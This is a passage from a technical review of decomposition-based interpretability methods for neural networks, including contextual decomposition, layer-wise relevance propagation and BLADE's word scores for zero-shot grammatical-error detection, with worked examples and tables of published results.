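Lobet and Chiaromonte therefore judge explanations by four criteria. An explanation should pick out the relevant part of the input (meaningfulness) and directly build the prediction (alignment, which here does not mean matching words between sentences). It should stay the same when the surrounding context is removed (robustness), and the highlighted part should be enough to recover the prediction (sufficiency). PiNets satisfy alignment by design, but the other three criteria need testing.

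Their main test was to detect triangles in artificial images of grey shapes, where the correct pixels were known. They trained 30 networks of each type. PiNets with a simple final module classified the images accurately, but their coefficients located the triangles little better than chance. With a module that preserved the image's spatial layout, the coefficients located the triangles much better, and more accurately than Grad-CAM, a common gradient-based method for making image maps. This advantage mostly disappeared when both methods used a cut-off tuned on the known answers. PiNets then matched Grad-CAM only with additions such as averaging ten networks, although training them with the correct pixels for just 25 images gave nearly perfect maps.

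In a second test, a PiNet learned to predict the flooded area in satellite images from the total number of flooded pixels. Its map of the water scored 0.256 for overlap with hand-drawn maps, where 1 is a perfect match. A network trained on the hand-drawn maps scored 0.332, so the PiNet did respectably for such coarse training data. The failure of the simple module is more informative about decomposition because it shows that a network's prediction can be an exact, readable sum of uninformative terms. Lobet and Chiaromonte acknowledge that their design still contains a black box, which now produces the coefficients instead of the features.

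### Splitting each layer into two parts

The networks people want to explain usually weren't designed to be explainable. Contextual decomposition, which Murdoch, Liu and Yu introduced for LSTMs in 2018, tracks the contribution of a chosen word or phrase through such a network. At each layer, it splits the representation into β + γ, where β is the part that comes from the chosen words and γ is everything else, including interactions between the chosen words and the rest of the input. *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) extended the method to other kinds of networks.

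A layer that multiplies by weights is easy to split because W(β + γ) = Wβ + Wγ. Many layers also add a constant, called a bias, which Singh and colleagues divide in proportion to the sizes of Wβ and Wγ. A ReLU layer is harder to split. Suppose "good" contributes β = 2 and "not" contributes γ = −3 to a unit that responds to praise. The total is −1, so the unit outputs 0, and the two parts of the output must sum to 0.

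Singh and colleagues apply the ReLU to β alone and assign the remainder to γ:

- β becomes ReLU(2) = 2
- γ becomes ReLU(−1) − ReLU(2) = −2

An alternative averages over the two orders in which the parts could arrive, as a Shapley value does:

- β becomes ½ [ReLU(2) + ReLU(−1) − ReLU(−3)] = 1
- γ becomes ½ [ReLU(−3) + ReLU(−1) − ReLU(2)] = −1

Both splits are exact. If the next layer multiplies the unit's output by 5, the contributions become 10 and −10 under the first rule and 5 and −5 under the second, even though the unit's output is 0. Singh and colleagues started with rules adapted from the LSTM method, then changed the treatment of ReLUs and biases because the original rules worked poorly on deep image networks. That is a sensible engineering reason, but it means the network alone did not determine the rule.

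The choice of rule also affects how negation appears. With both words of "not good" in β, β = −1 and γ = 0, so the phrase scores 0 under either rule. Under the first rule, "good" alone scores 2 and "not" alone scores ReLU(−3) = 0. The phrase scores 2 less than the sum of its words' scores, and this difference shows the interaction between them. Under the averaged rule, "good" scores 1 and "not" scores −1, which sum to 0, so the same comparison no longer shows the interaction.

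### Building phrases from words

A sentence of 20 words contains 210 phrases of adjacent words, too many to show a user. Singh and colleagues select among them with agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), which starts from the highest-scoring words and tries adding a neighbouring word to each. It ranks the longer phrases by how much the addition changed the score, keeps the highest-ranked, and repeats until it has covered the sentence. For "not very good", the resulting tree could show that "very" strengthens "good" and that "not" then reverses "very good".

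An LSTM wrongly classified one film review as positive. ACD correctly scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and a later phrase about failing to lift the film out of the ordinary as negative. The score went wrong only when the two phrases were joined, which a list of word scores could not have shown. In an image that a network labelled "puck", the hockey player's skates also supported the label, which suggests that the network had learned to associate skates with pucks.

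To test whether such trees help people, Singh and colleagues showed eleven graduate students at their own university explanations from two versions of a network, one of them damaged by shuffling some of its weights, and asked them to pick the more accurate version. On film reviews, only ACD and plain contextual decomposition beat the 50% expected from guessing, and the gap between those two was not statistically significant. On photographs, only ACD beat guessing, but its lead over the other methods was too uncertain to rely on (p-values between 0.07 and 0.15). The students also ranked ACD as the most trustworthy method on both datasets, which is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

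In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits to fool a network. Across five kinds of attack, the order in which ACD added pixels to its tree for the altered image had a correlation of 0.59 to 0.76 with the order for the original. When the trees were built from occlusion scores instead, the correlation was only 0.13 to 0.26. They conclude that ACD captures fundamental features of an image. But the attacks changed the network's predictions, so a tree that barely changes may be missing what caused the new prediction.

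### How LSTMs combine words

The part of a phrase's score that its words do not account for separately can be useful in its own right. Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, used it to measure how strongly an LSTM combines two sets of words, A and B. They run contextual decomposition three times to get the β parts of the hidden state for A, for B and for both together, and compute

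DI(A, B) = ‖h_AB − (h_A + h_B)‖ / ‖h_AB‖

where the double bars mean the length of a vector. If the parts are (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (3, 1) for both, the difference is (2, 0) and DI is 2/√10, or about 0.63. A value of 0 would mean that the words contribute independently.

In English text, DI was generally higher for words that were closer in the sentence's grammatical structure, even when Saphra and Lopez compared only pairs the same number of words apart. So the LSTM seems to build up meaning partly according to grammatical structure, although it wasn't explicitly taught any grammar.

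They then studied how this develops during training, using artificial sequences with a rule like the one linking "either" to "or". Each opening symbol was followed by a fixed number of other symbols and then a closing symbol. In one training set, the sequences between these two symbols also appeared often elsewhere, so the LSTM could memorise them. After training on this set, it failed to predict the closing symbol when the sequence in between was new.

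When Saphra and Lopez isolated the opening symbol's contribution, they found that the LSTM had learned the link, although its outputs alone suggested that it had not learned the rule. It had learned the link earlier than an LSTM trained without familiar sequences. DI between the opening symbol and the sequence after it was also much higher, so the prediction had come to depend on the two in combination. Attributing the prediction to each symbol separately would probably not have revealed this.

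These findings depend on the decomposition separating the chosen words from the rest, which it does only approximately. The two parts summed to the logits with an average error below 0.001%. Saphra and Lopez point out a second kind of error that this figure does not measure, which is that changing a word outside the chosen set can still alter β.

### Contextual decomposition in transformers

In a transformer, the decomposition can either hold the attention weights fixed or split them too. Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers*, first held the weights fixed and split only the vectors. Their method, CD-T, can also start from a component of the network instead of a word. For an attention head (one of several attention steps that run in parallel in a layer), γ is the head's average output, and β is its output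 on this input minus that average. CD-T then computes how much of β reaches the logits or a later head.

They used CD-T to look for a circuit in a transformer that predicted tumour grades from 2,907 prostate cancer reports. The search works backwards, finding the heads that most affect the logits, then the heads that most affect those, and so on. With all other heads set to their average outputs, the 30 heads selected with CD-T recovered 46.0% of the full model's logit for the correct grade. Path patching, an older technique that reruns the model with altered activations, found 18 heads that recovered 41.9%, while randomly chosen heads recovered about 1%. CD-T's higher recovery may only reflect its larger circuit. It took a little under two hours for each level of the circuit, about half as long as path patching.

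Heads in the last layers attended mostly to punctuation and to words such as "score" and "grade", while those a few layers earlier attended to the numbers themselves. Input attributions leave out this kind of detail about where the model combines evidence. CD-T was less impressive at explaining predictions to people. In a survey of eleven students, it helped them identify the better of two models more than LIME or SHAP did, but integrated gradients did about as well on film reviews and better on news articles.

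*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) revises the method to split the attention weights as well. The revised method computes matching scores from the chosen part alone, applies softmax to get the chosen part's weights, and assigns the remainder of the true weights to γ. This remainder can be negative, although real attention weights never are. For example, if the chosen part contributes 0 to the matching scores of two words, softmax still gives it weights of 0.5 and 0.5. If the true weights are 0.9 and 0.1, γ gets 0.4 and −0.4.

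Even so, the revised version did well on three standard tasks, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Its average ROC AUC for recovering the heads in circuits that researchers had found by hand was 97%, where 50% is chance. It ran in seconds, while ACDC, an automated search that relies on rerunning the model, often took hours. Hsu and colleagues also report circuits that fully reproduced the models' performance with fewer heads than the alternatives needed. Agreement with a circuit found by hand is good evidence that the method finds important heads, but the XOR experiments showed that a network may contain several circuits that work.

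### Passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2015, starts from the output. It treats the logit as the total relevance and passes it back layer by layer to the input. The total should stay constant from layer to layer, so the process can stop partway, as *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) does to measure the relevance of attention heads.

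In a layer of weights, each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to it. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, give the rule as

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

where zⱼ is the total arriving at unit *j* and a small number added to the denominator prevents division by zero. If two inputs contribute 6 and −4 to a unit with relevance 1, they get 6/2 = 3 and −4/2 = −2. A ReLU passes relevance back unchanged. Biases absorb some of the total, so the words' relevances add up exactly to the logit only in a network without biases.

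Transformers need further rules for attention and for normalisation layers, which rescale each vector to a standard size. Suppose attention multiplies a weight of 0.75 by a value of 4, and the result, 3, has a relevance of 3. Ali and colleagues (2022) treat the weight as a constant, so the value gets all the relevance. AttnLRP, from Achtibat and colleagues (2024), splits the relevance equally, giving 1.5 to the weight and 1.5 to the value. It then passes the weight's share back through the softmax to the representations that were compared to produce the weight, so a word can get credit for directing attention to another word.

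For the softmax, AttnLRP multiplies each matching score by the gradient, which does not preserve total relevance. If two matching scores are both 0, for example, the attention weights are 0.5 each, but multiplying by a score of 0 gives 0, so the relevance of those weights is not passed further back. Arras and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that softmax gives a non-zero output even when all its inputs are zero, so part of that output behaves like a bias.

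Normalisation needs a special rule because multiplying each input by its ordinary gradient gives contributions that do not sum to the logit. For example, dividing the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). If the logit is the first entry, 0.6, the contributions are 0.384 and −0.384, which sum to 0 because scaling the vector does not change the logit. Decomposition methods commonly treat the divisor as a constant instead. The contributions are then 0.6 and 0, which sum to the logit but ignore the second entry's effect on the divisor.

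With rules like these, LRP needs only one backward pass through the network, using altered gradients. This efficiency has made it attractive outside language. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses LRP in forecasting, averaging the absolute relevance of each variable over many predictions. The average measures a variable's overall influence, but the absolute values no longer add up to any forecast.

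### Testing the propagation rules

A third method for transformers, ALTI-Logit, splits the logit among the layers and traces the attention outputs back to words, but leaves the contributions of the other layers (the feed-forward layers) unassigned to any word. In the earlier evaluations that Arras and colleagues cite, each method came out ahead of the ones it was tested against:

| Method | Did better than |
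|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | Erasing words, integrated gradients, other gradient and attention methods |
| LRP with constant attention weights | Attention methods, gradient times input |
| AttnLRP | LRP with constant attention weights, other gradient and attention methods |

These results favour AttnLRP over the older version of LRP, but they don't rank it against ALTI-Logit. Arras and colleagues designed a common test for all three, based on grammar. In "the keys to the cabinet are", for example, the verb must agree with "keys". They take the difference between the logits for the singular and plural verb forms in BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3, and decompose it over the words. They then measure, for instance, how much of the positive relevance falls on the subject. The test has the advantage of using natural sentences with a known grammatical answer, but it measures faithfulness only if the model uses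 the subject to choose the verb form. If a model relied on another word, a faithful method would score badly.

No such test removes the need to choose a rule. LRP gives a third answer for the unit that received 2 from "good" and −3 from "not". It assigns neither word any relevance through that unit, because the unit outputs 0 and so contributes nothing to the next layer.

| Rule | "good" | "not" |
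|---|---|---|
| ReLU(β), following "good" | 2 | −2 |
| ReLU(β), following "not" | 0 | 0 |
| Average over both orders | 1 | −1 |
| LRP | 0 | 0 |

All four rows sum to the unit's output, and the first two use the same rule but choose different words. Removing "not" raises the output from 0 to 2 and removing "good" leaves it at 0, but no row matches both effects. A claim that "not" cancelled "good" at a particular layer is therefore best treated as a prediction, which researchers can test by replacing what "not" contributes at that layer and checking whether the logit for "positive" rises.

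## Finding the words behind a sentence-level label

The last step of a PiNet is already a sum, so splitting it requires no special rule. Schmaltz applied a similar idea to text in BLADE (binary labelling via a convolutional decomposition), which he first described in 2019 and published in *Computational Linguistics* in 2021. BLADE adds a small final layer to a large language model and splits only that layer's output among the words.

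His main task was finding grammatical errors. He trained the model on sentences labelled only for whether they contained an error, then used the word scores to mark which words were wrong. Researchers call this zero-shot sequence labelling, because the model gets no word-level labels in training. The approach could save annotators time, since judging a whole sentence is probably quicker than marking every wrong word in it. The decomposition is also unusually easy to check on this task, because human annotators have marked the errors in the test sentences.

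### From a sentence score to word scores

The underlying language model is BERT, a transformer trained to fill in masked words in 3.3 billion words of text. Schmaltz used the large version and kept its 340 million parameters fixed. For each word, he joined the vectors from BERT's top four layers to an ordinary word vector of 300 numbers, giving a combined vector of 4,396 numbers.

The new layer is a convolution with 1,000 filters, each of which applies the same weighted sum to every word's 4,396 numbers. After a ReLU, max-pooling keeps each filter's highest value in the sentence. A linear layer then combines these 1,000 values into two logits, one for the positive class ("contains an error") and one for the negative class ("correct").

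Each of these values comes from a known place in the sentence, so the logits can be traced back to words. The positive score of word *n* is

s⁺ₙ = b⁺ + Σₘ w⁺ₘ · gₘ · [word *n* is in the window where filter *m* peaks]

Here gₘ is the highest value of filter *m*, w⁺ₘ is its weight in the positive logit, and b⁺ is that logit's bias. The square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. A filter's window is the group of neighbouring words it covers. The negative score s⁻ₙ uses the negative logit's weights and bias, and the model flags a word as an error if s⁺ₙ − s⁻ₙ is above zero.

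For example, take a three-word sentence, two filters of width 1 and no bias. Filter 1 peaks at word 2 with a value of 2, and filter 2 peaks at word 3 with a value of 1. Their weights for the positive label are 1.5 and 0.5, and their weights for the negative label are −1 and 1.

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Sentence logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive score | 0 | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 3.5 |
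| Negative score | 0 | 2 × (−1) = −2 | 1 × 1 = 1 | −1 |
| Net score | 0 | 5 | −0.5 | 4.5 |

The net word scores sum to 4.5, which is the margin between the sentence's two logits. The model flags word 2 only.

With wider filters, the scores no longer sum to the margin. Suppose the sentence has a fourth word and both filters have width 2, with windows that start at the same words as before. The formula gives the first filter's full 5 to each of words 2 and 3, and the second filter's full −0.5 to each of words 3 and 4. The net scores are now 0, 5, 4.5 and −0.5, which sum to 9, twice the margin. Dividing each contribution by the filter's width would make the scores sum to the margin again.

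Biases cause a different problem, because the sentence's margin includes them once but the formula adds them to every word. If the positive bias is 0.2 higher than the negative one, the margin in the three-word example is 4.7, but the word scores are 0.2, 5.2 and −0.3, which sum to 5.1. The model would also flag word 1, although no filter peaks there. A smaller discrepancy arises because BERT splits rarer words into pieces and Schmaltz averages the pieces' scores. A word whose pieces score 4 and 0 therefore adds 2 to the total instead of 4.

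BLADE's main version uses filters of width 1 but keeps the biases and the averaging, so its word scores don't add up exactly to the sentence's margin. Flagging errors needs only the sign of each score, so the discrepancy matters little there, but it matters more to anyone reading the scores as shares of the prediction.

Even the exact version can differ sharply from the effect of removing a word. Suppose filter 1 has a value of 1.9 at word 1, just below its peak of 2 at word 2. Word 2 gets credit for the filter's full contribution of 5 to the margin, and word 1 gets none. But if word 2 were removed and the other values stayed the same, the peak would move to word 1 and the filter's contribution would fall only to 4.75.

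### Tests on learners' essays

Schmaltz tested BLADE on the FCE dataset of essays by learners of English, which has about 28,700 training sentences and 2,700 test sentences. Precision (P) is the share of flagged words that are errors, and recall (R) is the share of errors that the model flags. F1 combines the two as 2PR / (P + R).

In the main earlier method, from *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling*, Rei and Søgaard (2018) added an attention step to an LSTM and used the attention weights as word scores. They also added training objectives to make the weights behave like word labels. The gradient methods in the comparison instead score each word by how sensitive the sentence's training error is to changes in that word's vector.

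| Method | Precision | Recall | Word-level F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLADE with BERT, filters of width 1 | 47.67 | 36.70 | 41.47 |
| BLADE with BERT, filters of width 3 to 5 | 26.76 | 61.82 | 37.36 |
| BLADE without BERT | 20.43 | 50.75 | 29.13 |
| LSTM with attention | 28.04 | 29.91 | 28.27 |
| Gradients, LSTM with attention | 27.62 | 17.81 | 21.65 |
| Gradients, LSTM without attention | 29.49 | 16.07 | 20.80 |
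| Random guessing | 15.30 | 50.07 | 23.44 |
| Flagging every word | 15.20 | 100.00 | 26.39 |
| LSTM trained on word labels | 49.15 | 26.96 | 34.76 |

The best version of BLADE beat an LSTM trained on word labels, even though BLADE was trained without them. But much of that lead comes from BERT. Without it, BLADE scored 29.13, about the same as the earlier attention method and less than three points above a baseline that flags every word. Both gradient methods had a lower F1 than random guessing, although their precision was almost twice as high.

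Narrow filters also helped. The two versions with BERT classified whole sentences almost equally well, with F1 scores of 86.28 and 86.35 (always answering "error" gets 80.88), but the one with narrow filters had much higher precision on words. The worked example suggests that this is because a wide filter gives its full contribution to every word in its window, including correct words next to an error. The narrow version also had 1,000 filters instead of 300, so filter width may not explain the whole difference.

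Researchers on this task often prefer F0.5, which weights precision more heavily than recall, because they assume users dislike false alarms. BLADE scored 44.98, compared with 41.1 for an LSTM that was the best model trained on word labels in 2016. Newer models that used both BERT and word labels reached about 57. When Schmaltz also trained BLADE on the word labels, it scored 58.70, but he considered its lead over those newer models too small to matter in practice.

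He also tried to improve the word scores without word labels by adding a round of training called min-max. It pushed the lowest word score in every sentence below zero, since even a faulty sentence usually has some correct words. It pushed the highest score above zero in sentences with an error and below zero in the others. This raised precision to 54.87 and F0.5 to 46.62 but lowered F1 to 38.04.

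The highest-scoring words in the faulty training sentences were mostly misspellings such as "wating" and "noize", and the lowest-scoring words included names such as "Joseph". Real words such as "toe" and "lair" also scored highly, which suggests that the scores reflect context as well as spelling, though the model had already trained on these sentences.

### Matching a flag to a training word

Schmaltz also wanted users to be able to compare a flagged word with examples they could read. The 1,000 filter values at a word form its exemplar vector, a compact summary of what BERT computed there. He stored this vector for every word in the training set, along with the word's sentence, the model's prediction for the word and the sentence's true label.

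When the model flags a word in a new sentence, a search finds the nearest stored vector by Euclidean (straight-line) distance. In a procedure he calls exemplar auditing, the flag stands only if the model also flagged the matched training word. With two filters, for example, a flagged word might have the vector (2, 0.5). A stored word at (1.8, 0.4) is 0.22 away and one at (0.2, 1) is 1.87 away, so the flag stands only if the model also flagged the word at (1.8, 0.4).

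Some of the matches are easy to understand. The model flagged "informations" in "There are some informations you have asked me about", and the nearest training word was also "informations". In "giving an answer at this question", it flagged "at" and matched it to the same word in "I'm going to reply at your question". A teacher could show a student such a pair and attach an explanation to the stored example. Schmaltz found that matches tended to be farther away when the model was wrong, so a large distance is also a rough sign of an error.

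On the FCE test, requiring agreement raised precision from 47.67 to 56.36 and lowered recall from 36.70 to 26.92. The rule only removes flags, so recall could not have risen. These figures imply that it removed about 38% of the flags and about a third of those removed were correct. F0.5 rose slightly, to 46.24, but F1 fell to about 36.4.

The rule lowered F0.5 for two versions of the model, from 46.62 to 44.39 for the min-max version and from 58.70 to 54.09 for the version trained on word labels. Both already had higher precision, so they gained less from having flags removed. The rule is also crude because it uses a single match from the database as a veto. Schmaltz later developed a weighted vote over several neighbours.

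### Updating a model through its database

The database is more useful when the type of text changes. A grammar checker for learners may also receive well-edited prose, so Schmaltz added 2,000 news sentences to the FCE test set and treated them as correct. The min-max model's F0.5 fell from 46.62 to 25.76 because the model flagged many words in the news sentences.

He then ran the model on another 50,000 news sentences and added their exemplar vectors to the database, labelled as correct. A flag now counted only if the model had also flagged the matched word and the matched sentence contained an error. This raised F0.5 to 42.30 without retraining the model.

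To find out what caused the improvement, he also tried the stricter rule and the news sentences separately.

| Sentences in the database | Condition for accepting a flag | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 25.76 |
| Learners' essays | The model also flagged the match | 28.10 |
| Learners' essays | As above, and the matched sentence contains an error | 28.13 |
| Essays and news | The model also flagged the match | 27.75 |
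| Essays and news | As above, and the matched sentence contains an error | 42.30 |

Neither change helps much by itself. The model makes similar mistakes on the stored news sentences and the new ones, so a false flag in the test often agrees with a false flag on the stored sentence it is matched to. The label corrects this by marking the stored sentence as free of errors. Schmaltz obtained a similar result without the min-max training. F0.5 rose from 23.76 to 44.07, compared with 28.66 when the database held only the essays.

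But every news sentence in the database had the same label, so the rule could work mostly by rejecting any flag whose nearest match comes from a news sentence. It would then also reject flags on real mistakes in news stories. The experiment could not test for this because it treated all 2,000 news sentences in the test as correct. Schmaltz notes that users could also add incorrect sentences to the database, but he did not simulate this.

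The improvement also came with lower recall. The model found 29.10% of the errors without a database, 20.03% with a database of essays, and 17.62% once the news sentences were added under the stricter rule. Some errors in the essays presumably had a closer match in the news than in other essays.

Training on the 50,000 news sentences worked less well, giving an F0.5 of 33.25 with min-max training and 28.56 without it. Schmaltz suspects that the training set now had too many correct sentences. He acknowledges that giving the faulty sentences more weight might fix this, so the experiment doesn't show that a database is better than careful retraining. A database does avoid retraining for each new kind of text, though storing and searching more vectors takes additional memory and computation.

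Schmaltz ran similar tests on film reviews. Crowd workers had reversed each review's sentiment with small edits, and he treated the words they changed in the positive version as the correct answers. A model trained on 3,400 original reviews classified 92.8% of the original test reviews correctly, but its word-level F0.5 was only 10.5, against 6.0 for random guessing. The answers may be part of the problem. For instance, they include "not" as a positive word in a sentence where a worker had deleted it.

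On the rewritten reviews, the same model scored 11.2 at the word level. Requiring the match to come from a positive review and to have a positive prediction raised this to 15.8 with original reviews in the database and 18.3 with rewritten ones. A model trained on both kinds of review scored 22.0 without a database. Here, replacing the original reviews in the database with rewritten ones gave only a modest gain. Word labels helped more, raising the score to 29.1 with the rewritten reviews in the database. However, annotators would have to supply those labels.

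The word scores also revealed a side effect of the rewriting. Schmaltz trained a separate model to distinguish original reviews from rewritten ones, and it was right 79.6% of the time. "Not" and "bad" were among its strongest signs of a rewritten review, although both words were about equally common in the two sets. The workers had used them in combinations that ordinary reviewers seldom write, such as "hugely not recommended". A classifier trained on the rewritten reviews could learn these unusual combinations along with the sentiment.

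### What the word scores explain

BLADE's word scores come directly from terms in the model's calculation, so they are more likely to be faithful to it than scores from a separate model that imitates it. But each filter takes BERT's vector at a word as input, and by the top layers, attention has mixed information from the whole sentence into that vector. The decomposition therefore shows which words' vectors the final layer relied on, but the evidence in those vectors may have come from other words.

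In "not good", for instance, BERT could encode the negation mainly in its vector for "not" or in its vector for "good". A filter that detects negated praise would then peak at that word, and BLADE would give it all the credit. The "informations" sentence has the same problem. Annotators also marked "are" as an error, but it is wrong only because the noun should be the singular "information", so a flag on "are" would depend on a later word.

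Tracing the vectors back through BERT would need one of the layer-by-layer methods and its rules for attention and normalisation. BLADE avoids those rules by leaving nearly all of the network unexplained. The linear layer it splits has 2,002 parameters and the filters have about 4.4 million, compared with 340 million in BERT.

Agreement with annotators measures how plausible the scores are, so it cannot settle whether they are faithful. BLADE's success on the FCE suggests that BERT keeps much of the evidence about an error near the wrong word. Schmaltz speculates that this depends on BERT's training, since filling in masked words requires useful information at every position. He did not test this against other kinds of training, and he leaves open whether the exemplar vectors would work as well if BERT and the new layer were trained together.

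The training examples are not a complete explanation either. An exemplar vector contains the values of all 1,000 filters at a word, but only the filters that peak there affect the word's score. The vector in the earlier example of a match was (2, 0.5). If the second filter peaked at another word, the 0.5 would help choose the match but wouldn't affect the word's score. In a sentence of 20 words, each word has on average at most 50 of the 1,000 peaks, so about 950 of the numbers in a typical exemplar vector don't affect its word's score.

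A close match therefore means that the network represents two words similarly, which is useful to know when checking a flag. It doesn't show that the training sentence caused the flag, or that the flag would disappear if the model had trained without that sentence. Schmaltz likewise warns that the method is not suited to explaining a model in the formal sense, and recommends it for labelling words and analysing data. In the published article, he adds that attention-style word scores are useful but not sufficient, because models that classify sentences equally well can highlight different words. He offers the link to labelled examples as a way to check such scores.

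### Later attempts to label words

Bujel, Yannakoudakis and Rei (2021) also found that transformers make it hard to tie a sentence label to particular words. In *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling for Transformer-based Sentence Classifiers*, they put Rei and Søgaard's attention step on top of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. The step gives each word a score ãᵢ between 0 and 1, then divides each score by the sum of all the scores to get the attention weights. But RoBERTa had already spread information across the sentence, so the step tended to give almost every word a high score.

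Their remedy was to square the scores first:

aᵢ = ãᵢ² / Σₖ ãₖ²

Scores of 0.9 and 0.3 would normally give weights of 0.75 and 0.25, but squaring the scores first changes the weights to 0.9 and 0.1. This pushes the model toward concentrating on fewer words during training. In one scientific sentence, the original version scored nearly every word 0.99. The squared version gave high scores to "may" and "seems", the two words annotators had marked as expressing uncertainty, but it also wrongly gave a high score to "not".

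They compared the methods on two sets of essays (the FCE and BEA 2019) and on detecting words that express uncertainty (CoNLL 2010). They also tested LIME, using 5,000 masked versions of each sentence.

| Method | FCE F1 | BEA 2019 F1 | CoNLL 2010 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 23.19 | 16.73 | 1.63 |
| Rei and Søgaard's LSTM | 28.73 | 18.53 | 72.42 |
| LIME | 24.60 | 2.09 | 57.14 |
| Best single attention head | 24.34 | 19.69 | 25.64 |
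| Added attention step | 32.16 | 22.92 | 8.45 |
| Added attention step, squared | 33.31 | 24.35 | 67.28 |

LIME did little better than guessing on the FCE, even though Bujel and colleagues used some word labels to choose its cut-off score. Its score of 2.09 on BEA 2019 understates its performance, because the cut-off left it with a recall of only 1.13%. On average precision, which depends on the ranking of the words and needs no cut-off, LIME scored 31.41, compared with 27.01 for guessing. That is still poor, but the task may not suit LIME, because a sentence with several words masked may look ungrammatical whatever words remain.

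A low score also doesn't prove that LIME misdescribed the classifier, because the classifier may have relied on words the annotators did not mark. Bujel and colleagues say that they measured plausibility and that how to evaluate faithfulness remains an open question. Whether attention weights explain a prediction at all is a separate dispute. Bujel and colleagues also cite a study by Thorne and colleagues in which LIME was better than attention at finding the words people used to explain how two sentences were related, but was 1,000 times slower.

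The squared version scored 33.31 on the FCE, well below BLADE's 41.47, but BLADE used a larger language model and Bujel and colleagues did not include it in their comparison. The two methods also make different kinds of mistakes. The squared version had a recall of 85.36 and a precision of 20.76, so it flagged roughly 62% of the words in the test. BLADE flagged far fewer words, and its flags were correct more than twice as often.

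Longer texts make the problem worse. Bujel, Caines and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the Needle in a Haystack*, found that the attention step performed significantly worse on top of Longformer, a transformer designed for long documents. Running RoBERTa on one sentence at a time gave better word labels on sentiment datasets and took less time. This fits the idea that mixing is the obstacle, since RoBERTa then cannot spread information between sentences.

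A different approach trains the model to select its evidence. Earlier systems of this kind used one network to select words, another to classify the text and a third to classify it from the words left over. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, combined the three roles in one transformer, which made training more stable. They report state-of-the-art agreement with human annotations without using word labels. This agreement again measures plausibility, but the leftover words provide a more direct check on the selection. If the model can still classify the text from them, the selection left out some of the evidence.

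## Rewriting a prediction as a vote of nearby training examples

Exemplar auditing uses the nearest training word only to accept or reject a flag, so the score still comes from the network. In his 2021 article, Schmaltz also replaced the score with a nearest-neighbour approximation, a weighted sum over several nearby training words. The sum closely approximates the network's output, but it is better evidence of how far to trust a prediction than of how the network produced it.

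### The weighted vote

The 2021 version had two classes and eight neighbours. In 2022, Schmaltz and Rasooly extended it to any number of classes and used 25 neighbours. For a new example x, they approximate the network's logit for class *c* as

fᶜ(x) ≈ βᶜ + Σₖ wₖ · [tanh(fᶜ(xₖ)) + γᶜ · yₖᶜ]

The sum runs over the 25 training examples whose exemplar vectors are nearest to the new example's. Inside the bracket, fᶜ(xₖ) is the network's logit for neighbour *k*. The tanh function limits this logit to between −1 and 1, so one neighbour with a very large logit cannot outweigh the rest. The label yₖᶜ is 1 if the neighbour belongs to class *c* and −1 if it doesn't. The parameter γᶜ sets the weight of the true label, and βᶜ is a constant.

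The weights depend on each neighbour's distance Dₖ from the new example:

wₖ = exp(−Dₖ / η) / Σⱼ exp(−Dⱼ / η)

The weights are positive and sum to 1. A low temperature η puts nearly all the weight on the closest neighbour, and a high temperature spreads it almost evenly.

Each class has its own β and γ, and all classes share η, so C classes need 2C + 1 parameters, which is five for two classes and seven for three. The vote still needs the network to compute every exemplar vector, so it cannot replace the network.

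Schmaltz and Rasooly fit these parameters to the network's outputs. The sum includes the neighbours' true labels, but the fitting target for each example is the network's prediction, right or wrong. In the 2021 version, Schmaltz used half of a held-out set for this fitting and the other half to choose the version whose predictions differed from the network's on the fewest words.

For example, suppose a film review has only two neighbours, at distances 1 and 2, and that η = 1, β = 0 and γ = 1. Since e⁻¹ is about 0.368 and e⁻² about 0.135, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The nearer neighbour has a positive label and a logit of 1.1 for the positive class, so its value is tanh(1.1) + 1 = 1.8. The farther one has a negative label and a logit of −0.55, so its value is −0.5 − 1 = −1.5. The score for the new review is

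0.73 × 1.8 + 0.27 × (−1.5) ≈ 0.91

The nearer review contributes about 1.3 and the farther one about −0.4, and the vote is positive.

The label term lets the vote differ from the network's prediction where the network got training examples wrong. If the nearer review were actually negative and the network had misclassified it, its value would be 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. The score would fall to about −0.55, and the vote would be negative.

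### Accuracy and agreement

Schmaltz and Rasooly compared the vote with the network on several tasks. In the protein task, the network labels each amino acid in a chain as part of a helix, part of a strand or neither. TS115 and CASP12 are two test sets for this task. The tweets are used to test a network trained only on film reviews. The grammar test set is the mixture of learners' essays and news sentences described earlier.

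| Test | Measure | Network | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure, TS115 | Accuracy | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Protein structure, CASP12 | Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Film reviews | Accuracy | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Tweets | Accuracy | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Grammar, essays and news | F0.5 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

The vote works partly because training examples very close to the new example must have similar logits to it. In the protein network, each logit is a weighted sum of the 1,000 numbers in the exemplar vector, plus a constant. Two examples' logits can therefore differ by at most the distance between their vectors times the length of the weight vector. If that length is 0.5 and the distance is 2, the logits differ by at most 1. The experiments therefore mainly show that new examples usually have neighbours close enough for the vote to work.

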